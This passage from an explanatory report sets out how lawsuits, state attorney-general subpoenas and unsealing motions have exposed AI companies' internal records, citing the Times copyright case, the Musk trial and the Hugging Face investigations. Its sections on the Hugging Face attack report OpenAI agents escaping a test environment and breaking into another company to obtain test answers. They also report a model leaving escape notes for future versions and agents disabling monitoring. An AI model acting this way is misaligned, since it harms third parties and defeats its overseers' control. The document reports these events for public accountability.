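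The Times wanted to know how much of its work was in the training data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently, and offered to let the Times's experts search it on laptops in a room in San Francisco. The Times and the other publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in court, say the experts faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' programs and search results from one of the machines.

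#### The preservation order

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's conversations with users. The Times had written to OpenAI in January 2024 to remind it to keep them, but OpenAI continued to delete some. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted."

Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the answers that paying customers got by connecting their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had previously kept these answers for 30 days. Chief executive Sam Altman said the Times's request set a bad precedent and that OpenAI would fight any demand that compromised its users' privacy. The objection was reasonable because the order affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case and had chosen not to save their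 chats.

Later proceedings ended the general duty to keep new conversations, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025). In September 2025, the court denied OpenAI's broad request for the prompts and answers from the Times's internal AI tool, because they had little to do with the copyright claims and the Times would have had to review tens of thousands of entries.

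#### The fight over 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million.

Sample size matters most when someone is looking for something rare. Under Cochran's formula, a standard statistical formula for sample size, about 9,600 records are enough to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point at the usual 95% confidence level. But if ChatGPT repeated a news article in one conversation out of 100,000, a sample of 9,600 would probably contain no examples. The 20 million sample would contain about 200, and the 120 million sample about 1,200.

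OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) proposed instead to search them for text matching the publishers' articles and provide only the matches. This would have exposed far fewer users, but text matching can miss paraphrases and summaries. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy argument a pretext.

Wang sided with the publishers in her *Order* of November 7, 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than the company's removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the conversations. She also cited a music publishers' suit against Anthropic in which a judge had ordered the company to hand over a sample of 5 million records. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, noting that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and that no precedent required a court to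 choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, but it had used an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion passages, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". The company provided a version with fewer redactions in late January 2026.

#### The accusation that OpenAI destroyed evidence

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The conversations came from Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on how often its models repeated copyrighted text.

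The publishers learned more about Giraffe from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements about the company's data. Wang found that he had been badly prepared for his first deposition and ordered a second. It took place in April 2026, six weeks after the main discovery period ended. The publishers say his answers showed that OpenAI had been able to search for their articles all along.

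On July 9, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They say the company compressed tens of billions of conversations into a form it could not search, and deleted billions more. They also object to the sample of 20 million conversations, because OpenAI replaced about a million that it had deleted and another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The motion says OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, although those figures add up to about 9%.

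The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, make OpenAI pay some of their legal costs, and accept as fact that ChatGPT repeated their work on a substantial scale. Under federal rules, a judge can limit the use of evidence if the loss of data has harmed the other side. The judge can tell jurors that they may assume the lost data was damaging only if the judge finds that the company meant to keep it from being used.

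OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade users' privacy as its case weakened. In its formal reply on August 14, OpenAI described its conduct as routine for a heavily contested case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Microsoft asked the court not to let any penalty against OpenAI harm Microsoft's defense (MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026)).

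Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because the public version of Monaco's testimony is largely blacked out (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The publishers' best evidence is what Wang found about the redactions and the first deposition. Their claim that OpenAI lied about its search tools is harder to assess. Searching a prepared set of 78 million conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones, so OpenAI could have been able to do the first but not the second. But Monaco told the court in May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs", and 78 million conversations is a large dataset by most standards.

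OpenAI also told the publishers in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations had been on a computer available to the publishers' experts since April 2025. If so, the company spent months fighting a request for data that their experts could already access but that the publishers did not know how to find.

#### What the public learned

In September 2026, the court unsealed a memorandum quoting internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, suggested that the copying might be the "largest theft of labor in human history."

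These remarks could matter a great deal in court, because copying is less likely to count as fair use if it produces a substitute for the original. But the publishers' lawyers picked these quotations from a huge collection of documents, and the full messages might give a different impression.

Both sides asked Stein in September to decide the main questions without a trial. He allowed 56 outside briefs on November 6 but had not ruled by mid-November. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that 10.8 million works are at issue for the publishers.

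The publishers went through at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings on discovery to reach this point. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its suits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. Few families or nonprofits could afford that unless their lawyers worked for a share of the award.

### How the claim limits what comes out

After almost three years, the Times case has revealed a lot about how OpenAI collects text, stores conversations and tests its models for copying. It has produced almost nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, because those subjects are irrelevant to copyright. A judge would reject a newspaper's request for bioweapons tests, even one made for excellent public-interest reasons.

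| Claim | Internal safety information it could reach | What it would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury from self-harm advice, as in *Raine* | Tests of conversations about suicide, staff warnings, records of the model's launch | Tests of bioweapons knowledge and hacking ability |
| Copyright, as in the Times case | Training data, tests for copied text, samples of users' conversations | Most other safety tests and incident logs |
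| Theft of trade secrets | Code and messages connected with the alleged theft | Most safety tests |
| False advertising | Tests that bear on what the company advertised | Tests of risks the advertising never mentioned |
| Unsafe frontier development, as in *Irreplaceable* | Incident logs, containment plans, tests of dangerous abilities | Records with no connection to the alleged dangers |

The nonprofits' suit therefore has the best chance of obtaining the records that matter most for frontier safety, but its legal theory is the least tested. Because the plaintiffs want to stop future conduct, they could argue for access to tests of the companies' unreleased models. The companies would object strongly, and a judge might let only outside lawyers and experts see those documents.

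Injury suits have a firmer legal basis and can sometimes uncover information about risks unrelated to the injury. Suppose OpenAI's leaders approved GPT-4o based on a single memo that covered self-harm, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Raines could demand the memo because of its section on self-harm. OpenAI might want to black out the rest, but many federal judges disapprove of redacting parts of a relevant document just because they concern another subject. If a California judge took the same view, the family's lawyers would see all three sections, though the protective order would probably bar them from telling anyone about the other two.

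## Subpoenas by state attorneys general

A state attorney general could subpoena an OpenAI memo about biological weapons before suing anyone. A family suing OpenAI over a relative's self-harm might see the same memo only because another section covered self-harm.

Every state has an attorney general, elected in most states, who enforces its consumer protection laws. Attorneys general can find out what a company knows by issuing an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) cites an Axios report that on October 14, 2026, the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands about safety incidents.

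### Powers that private plaintiffs lack

An attorney general needs much less evidence than a shareholder does to investigate wrongdoing. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can demand records because it suspects a violation, or just because it "wants assurance" that there isn't one. State courts have generally given attorneys general similar freedom.

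An attorney general doesn't need an injured client either. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading people about its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and the appeals court upheld the findings on about 240,000 violations.

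Attorneys general also supervise charities, which gives them extra power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. California's attorney general can demand a charity's papers to check whether it is carrying out its purposes. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets from diversion for private profit. Bonta later cleared the company's restructuring under a binding agreement with security commitments that included OpenAI's safety committee, according to a Politico article summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He could therefore ask for the committee's records to check that OpenAI is following the agreement, an argument he would not have for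 requesting records from Alphabet or SpaceX.

The coalition could only ask Bonta to act. But anyone can send an attorney general a complaint, and a complaint that identifies a particular test or memo gives investigators something specific to demand.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main investigations of loss of control concern the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment. The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to tell the public. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face announced an intrusion in mid-July and said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but it did not yet know whose agent it was.

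OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved between machines on the company's research network until they found one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test they were taking, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

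Hugging Face later published a technical report counting more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. A group of state attorneys general cited that figure in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Reuters also reported that a model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints.

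### What Alabama demanded

Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena on August 20 and put it online, so outsiders can see exactly what an attorney general may ask for. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including:

- all documents about the July intrusion and the testing that led to it
- all documents about any other unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model
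- the names of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and documents about those concerns
- everything about the notes that models reportedly left for future versions, and what OpenAI did in response

A shareholder could not get most of this under Delaware's closed list. The request for names could discourage employees from speaking up, because answering it would require the company to compile a list of its internal critics.

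Alabama gave OpenAI 25 days to respond to its subpoena. It told the company to preserve all relevant documents, explain any that it had destroyed, and list everything it withheld as privileged. An employee must also swear that the search was complete and that OpenAI held back nothing except privileged material. That person could be prosecuted for a false statement, which makes it risky for a company to leave out an embarrassing memo.

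### How companies resist

Companies usually begin by negotiating. They object that a request is too broad, offer a shorter list of employees whose files they will search, and hand over documents in batches. They can also ask for a confidentiality agreement before producing trade secrets.

In most states, a company can refuse a subpoena without penalty until the attorney general asks a court to order compliance and a judge does so. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), a California judge asks whether the law authorizes the investigation, whether the demand is clear enough, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. Alabama's request for documents about the July attack would easily pass a test like this. Its request about every safety concern anyone has ever raised has no date limit, so a judge might narrow it. If a company defies the judge's order, the judge can hold it in contempt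 and fine it until it complies.

Companies can also sue first. Google persuaded a federal judge to block a 79-page subpoena from Mississippi's attorney general, but an appeals court reversed in 2016 because no state court had yet tried to enforce the subpoena. A federal court is more likely to step in if the attorney general seems to be punishing speech. In 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's demand for records from Media Matters, a watchdog group. The court thought he had probably retaliated against the group for its reporting on Elon Musk's social network, X.

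Even an unsuccessful challenge can cause a long delay. Massachusetts demanded Exxon Mobil's records on climate change in April 2016. Exxon argued that the state had no authority over a company based in Texas, and the state's highest court rejected the argument in April 2018. OpenAI could make the same objection in Alabama, though it would probably lose because it sells its products there. AI developers release new models every few months, so after a two-year delay the documents would describe systems that the company had already replaced.

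### *California v. OpenAI*

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He says it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also says the company was assuring the public at the time that it strictly controlled such tests.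 OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

Bonta also describes later incidents in which agents allegedly broke into foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The most important disclosure in the complaint is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

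That number is hard to interpret because, according to Bonta, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face would be alarming, but the total could include agents that briefly opened a blocked website. The figure is also his office's summary of what the company told it, not a quotation from an internal document. Even so, it is strong evidence that the July attack was not an isolated incident.

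Bonta says OpenAI produced very little in response to his subpoenas, sending only public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. If that is accurate, the state had received no internal communications. Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to search its files, so a slow start would not by itself prove obstruction. The redactions are harder to justify, because the state could have agreed to keep trade secrets confidential.

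In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri rejects this account, arguing that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He also says OpenAI has shared information with Bonta's office and will keep doing so.

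Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in October. OpenAI's publications also supplied some of Bonta's best evidence. Boone notes that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But publishing a report is different from answering a subpoena, because the company chooses what the report includes.

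By the time Bonta sued, most of what the public knew had come from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the press. His office mainly added the figure of 80, and the complaint's introduction does not make clear whether OpenAI gave it in answer to a subpoena or during talks. The lawsuit may reveal much more, because Bonta can now use civil discovery, with a judge already assigned to settle disputes over documents. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. No court had ruled on his claims by early December.

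### The Florida and Texas suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the company and Altman sold ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicides and helped people plan shootings. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists claims for deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

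Florida's complaint devotes many pages to OpenAI's internal affairs. Uthmeier alleges that the company promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but provided only 1% to 2%, and that it tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed. He also says that Altman, citing legal advice, told OpenAI's president that a model did not need a safety review. The company's general counsel, when asked about this, replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression."

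The two sections on how Altman ran OpenAI and what its leaders knew rely mainly on an April 2026 New Yorker article, statements by former employees, and testimony and diary entries from Musk's lawsuit against the company. Uthmeier cites no subpoena as a source for any of this. Musk's private suit gave Florida evidence it might otherwise have spent months trying to obtain.

Texas sued OpenAI on October 23. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Paxton wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and require a court-appointed expert to approve new models. He is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The suit has two counts, one under the state's consumer protection law and one under its law on children's online safety. Bot Mutiny found that Paxton supports them by citing other lawsuits and news reports. Parts of his petition closely follow Florida's, including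 an accusation that OpenAI grew through "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users." The suit may lead to new documents later, but the petition added little to what the public knew about OpenAI's safety testing.

### Secrecy, elections and settlements

An attorney general can investigate a company without owning shares in it. SpaceX's bylaws keep most shareholders from suing in court, but they don't stop a state from enforcing its laws against xAI. Attorneys general also tend to publicize their suits, so anyone can read the allegations for free.

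The documents behind the allegations are much harder to see. In California, an official who reveals confidential business information obtained by subpoena commits a misdemeanor unless an exception applies, such as for use in court. The state's public-records law also exempts investigative files. Outsiders may not know that an investigation exists. California had been investigating Facebook over Cambridge Analytica for more than a year before the public found out in November 2019, when the state asked a judge to enforce its subpoenas.

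Elections influence which companies and harms attorneys general investigate. When Paxton sued OpenAI, he was in a close race for the US Senate, and *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) described Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, as "fueling" Paxton's campaign. Paxton's claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason to check them against the evidence. Politicians may also prefer to pursue harms that voters already worry about. Bernama reported that a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on topics including advertising, health data, children, older people and chatbots that flatter their users. Investigations of how developers contain their models became prominent only after the attack on Hugging Face.

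Many cases settle before a trial makes the evidence public. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims about facial recognition. An attorney general can also hold private talks with a company for a while instead of suing. In September 2025, after the Raines had sued OpenAI over their son's death, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman about children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). An attorney general can insist that a company publish its documents as part of a settlement, as the states did with the tobacco industry, but may have to accept less money or weaker safety commitments in return.

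## Getting court documents unsealed

Most of what a company hands over in a lawsuit stays secret unless someone insists on publication. Lawyers send the documents directly to each other, and since 2000 federal rules have barred them from filing discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. The public has a right to see many court records, but not documents that haven't been filed.

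### What a protective order does

Arguing over the secrecy of every page would take years, so the two sides usually agree on a protective order early in the case and the judge signs it. Under the order, the company labels its own documents confidential when it hands them over. The other side can challenge a label, but its lawyers usually prefer to spend their time trying to win the case.

The strictest label limits a document to a short list of people. For documents from OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) includes the newspapers' outside lawyers and their staff on that list. In-house lawyers can see a document only if they need it for the case and first sign an undertaking. Anyone with access must keep the material confidential and may not use it commercially, according to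 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. A reporter at The New York Times therefore can't read documents with this label, even when the newspaper's own lawyers have them.

The Supreme Court approved such restrictions in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a religious group had sued the newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper used discovery to get information about the group's donors and members. The court upheld an order that stopped the newspaper from publishing that information, but the order didn't cover anything the newspaper learned from other sources. If an employee leaked an AI company's test report to a journalist, a protective order covering the lawyers' copy would not stop the journalist from publishing the leaked one.

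Documents from discovery usually become public because a lawyer attaches them to a court filing or uses them as evidence at trial.

### The tests for sealing

A company can ask the judge to seal a document filed in court, but it has to justify the secrecy even if the other side agrees to it. *Lively v. Wayfarer Opinion re Sealing* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in a dispute between two film actors, describes a "presumption of immediate public access to judicial documents".

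Federal courts in California require "compelling reasons" for sealing papers that bear on the merits of a case. This test comes from *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), in which an appeals court held that embarrassment or the risk of further lawsuits is not enough. Lawyers for a journalist relied on it in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *McMillian v. X Corp. Motion to intervene and unseal* (2024). For papers on minor motions, such as most discovery disputes, a company needs only "good cause".

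California's state courts, where the Raines and Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, have their own rule for sealing records. The judge must find that an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access and supports sealing, that disclosure would probably harm that interest, that the sealing is as narrow as possible, and that no less restrictive measure would work.

| How the lawyers use the document | Federal court in California | California state court |
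| --- | --- | --- |
| They exchange it but never file it | No public right to see it | No public right to see it |
| They attach it to a motion about discovery | The company must show good cause to seal it | The sealing rule does not apply, so the company can keep it confidential more easily |
| They attach it to a motion that could decide the case | The company must show compelling reasons | The company must show an overriding interest |
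| They use it as evidence at trial | The company must show compelling reasons | The company must show an overriding interest |

A document can therefore stay sealed when it is filed with one motion and become public when it is filed with another. If the Raines attached an internal warning about GPT-4o to a motion to compel, OpenAI could probably keep it confidential. If they later used the warning to argue that the case should go to trial, OpenAI would have to meet the stricter test. It would have a good argument for sealing the details of an unfixed security flaw, but a poor one for sealing an employee's complaint that managers had rushed the launch.

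Companies sometimes lose requests to seal filings even on minor motions. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to seal parts of filings about preserving ChatGPT's data. OpenAI had said those parts contained "highly sensitive technological markers that pose data security threats", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

### How an outsider gets a document unsealed

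A journalist or nonprofit first has to find out that a sealed document exists. The court's docket lists most sealed filings, often with a short description, and the parties may have filed a redacted version. Lists of trial exhibits are also useful. When a news organization asked for one in Delaware, the judge wrote in an opinion posted by Delaware Courts that the parties should have filed the list publicly.

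It is then worth asking the lawyers on both sides whether they object, because they may no longer care. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. A law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal parts of the record, and neither side objected. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) granted the request because nobody had shown that harm to privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.

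If a company objects, an outsider in federal court files a motion to intervene, asking to join the case only to seek unsealing. In California's state courts, any member of the public can ask for unsealing without intervening.

The journalist Jacob Silverman used the federal procedure to find out who owned X, formerly Twitter. Companies in federal court must disclose their owners so judges can check for conflicts of interest. In June 2023, a judge let X seal its list of owners over the opposing parties' objections, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024).

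Silverman filed his request on July 3, 2024. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Anoke v. Twitter Motion to intervene and unseal* (2024) is a useful model for similar requests. It includes a notice with a hearing date, a memorandum of legal arguments, and a proposed order for the judge to sign. The Reporters Committee, a nonprofit that represents journalists for free, argued that the First Amendment and older common law gave the public a right to the list.

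X opposed the motion, but the judge granted it on August 20, 48 days after Silverman filed. The list named nearly 100 investors, including Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and a Saudi prince, according to the Reporters Committee. In a companion case, Silverman waited 161 days for a similar ruling.

An outsider can ask a court to unseal documents even after a case has ended. But unsealing applies only to documents filed with the court. A journalist who wants discovery documents that were never filed has to persuade the judge to change the protective order, which is much harder.

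### *Musk v. OpenAI*

The largest release of OpenAI's internal documents so far came from a lawsuit by a competitor. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, first sued in February 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the organization's charitable mission to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the company's restructuring, and award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

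#### Who paid for the discovery

In American lawsuits, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and whoever produces documents pays to find and review them. Musk could afford these expenses for years. One of his expert witnesses, David Schizer, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 by the time he testified, according to Piedmont Exedra. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, complained in 2025 that both sides "have repeatedly over-litigated this case" (MLex, *OpenAI defenses in Musk lawsuit over nonprofit status narrowed by US judge*, 2025).

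Musk said he was defending a charity. OpenAI said he wanted to help xAI, the rival he had launched in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), though he could have had both motives.

OpenAI resisted some of Musk's most important requests. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce documents about the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*). Two months later, the company lost a dispute over documents about its restructuring plans, which it had wanted to keep from a possible bidder (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Can't Keep For-Profit Shift Docs From Musk*). Gonzalez Rogers also made OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever hand over a memo about Brockman that the board had reviewed before firing Altman, according to MLex (2025). These orders gave the documents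 to Musk's lawyers but did not make them public.

#### From sealed files to a public trial

In early January 2026, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of sworn depositions by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and two directors who had voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) noted that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman.

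The filings also contained passages from Brockman's diary. OpenAI responded to how Musk's lawyers had used them by publishing what it considered the missing context in *The truth Elon left out*. Other excerpts may also lack context, because each side chooses the pages that help it.

On January 15, Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. She later ordered the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). From May 4, the court also streamed live audio of the trial on YouTube, so the public could hear the testimony and read the exhibits without asking anyone to unseal them.

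Jurors saw a diary entry from August 2017 in which Brockman called a change in OpenAI's structure "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and wrote that it could take him to $1 billion. The exhibits also included five pages of texts between Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, from the days around Altman's dismissal.

#### Safety decisions and the 2023 board crisis

Most of the safety evidence came from witnesses rather than technical documents. Piedmont Exedra, KTVU's *Live updates* and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* covered it in detail.

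| Subject | What came out | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams | Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that OpenAI had dissolved two teams working on long-term risks | Strong, but already public in 2024 |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft released the model there before OpenAI's internal safety board had reviewed it, which worried OpenAI's directors | Fairly strong, though it concerns how the two companies followed a process, not whether the model caused harm |
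| GPT-4 Turbo | Musk's lawyer said that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one | Weak by itself, because the lawyer put this to an expert as an assumption |
| The board's trust in Altman | McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" | Strong evidence of what she believed; Altman denied trying to deceive the board |
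| Safety staff | Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that about 200 people worked on safety | Useful, but he is an OpenAI director defending its record |

The testimony about the board added the most to what the public already knew. When OpenAI summarized an outside law firm's investigation in March 2024, it blamed Altman's dismissal on a breakdown of trust and said product safety concerns had not caused it. McCauley's account supports the first part. The second is harder to accept fully, because directors who doubt what a chief executive tells them can't rely on what he says about safety. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, and that Murati said Altman did not always tell the truth.

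Some testimony helped OpenAI. Campbell agreed under questioning that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk acknowledged that xAI posed the same kind of safety risk he saw in other for-profit AI companies.

Published accounts of the trial mention no raw results from tests of dangerous abilities, no incident logs, and little about how OpenAI controls its current models. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. She also told Musk to stop talking about AI killing everyone. The central legal question was whether OpenAI had broken promises about its structure, so safety mattered mainly as evidence of whether its leaders had kept to the mission.

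#### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of charitable trust, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)). He said he would appeal.

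The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's mission, as Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) points out. The trial therefore gives neither OpenAI nor its critics proof of whether the company's safety decisions were sound.

The exhibits stayed public after Musk lost. Others soon used the evidence from his case, including Florida in its suit against OpenAI. Weld (2026) reported on May 22 in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* that OpenAI also had to give three executives' depositions to the authors and news organizations suing it in New York.

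### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California.

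On December 3, 2026, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held that the company and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because media coverage had already revealed many of the conversations.

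| OpenAI's argument | Corley's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Canadian police are still investigating the shooting | The police had not asked for sealing |
| British Columbia's privacy law protects the conversations | The reference was too vague, nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest, and its government opposed sealing |
| The US Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosing users' communications | OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT |

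Corley allowed some narrow redactions the plaintiffs requested. Conversations giving tactical advice or practical guidance on making explosives and other weapons will stay out of the public file for now, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the cases depend partly on how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

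She ordered the release of the other logs on December 8, so on December 5 the public had not yet seen them under her order. OpenAI could still ask an appeals court to intervene.

The ruling gives journalists and families a good argument in other chatbot cases, especially against claims that a user's privacy requires total secrecy. It is less useful for someone seeking the conversations of living users uninvolved in a lawsuit. The logs should show how ChatGPT responded to a dangerous user, but they won't show why OpenAI decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs will need internal messages or testimony to learn that, and OpenAI may try to seal those too.

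### Settlements and the Character.AI cases

A company that settles before trial can keep most of the evidence from becoming public. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, the company's service for talking to fictional characters. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

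In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case was heading for trial in November 2026, but in January 2026 court filings showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms.

Because of the settlements, executives and engineers will not testify in public in those cases about what they knew. Garcia's complaint and the judge's ruling remain available. But documents that lawyers obtained and never filed do not become public when a case ends. Protective orders often require the lawyers to return or destroy them. The model order used by federal courts in northern California, for example, gives lawyers 60 days to do so.

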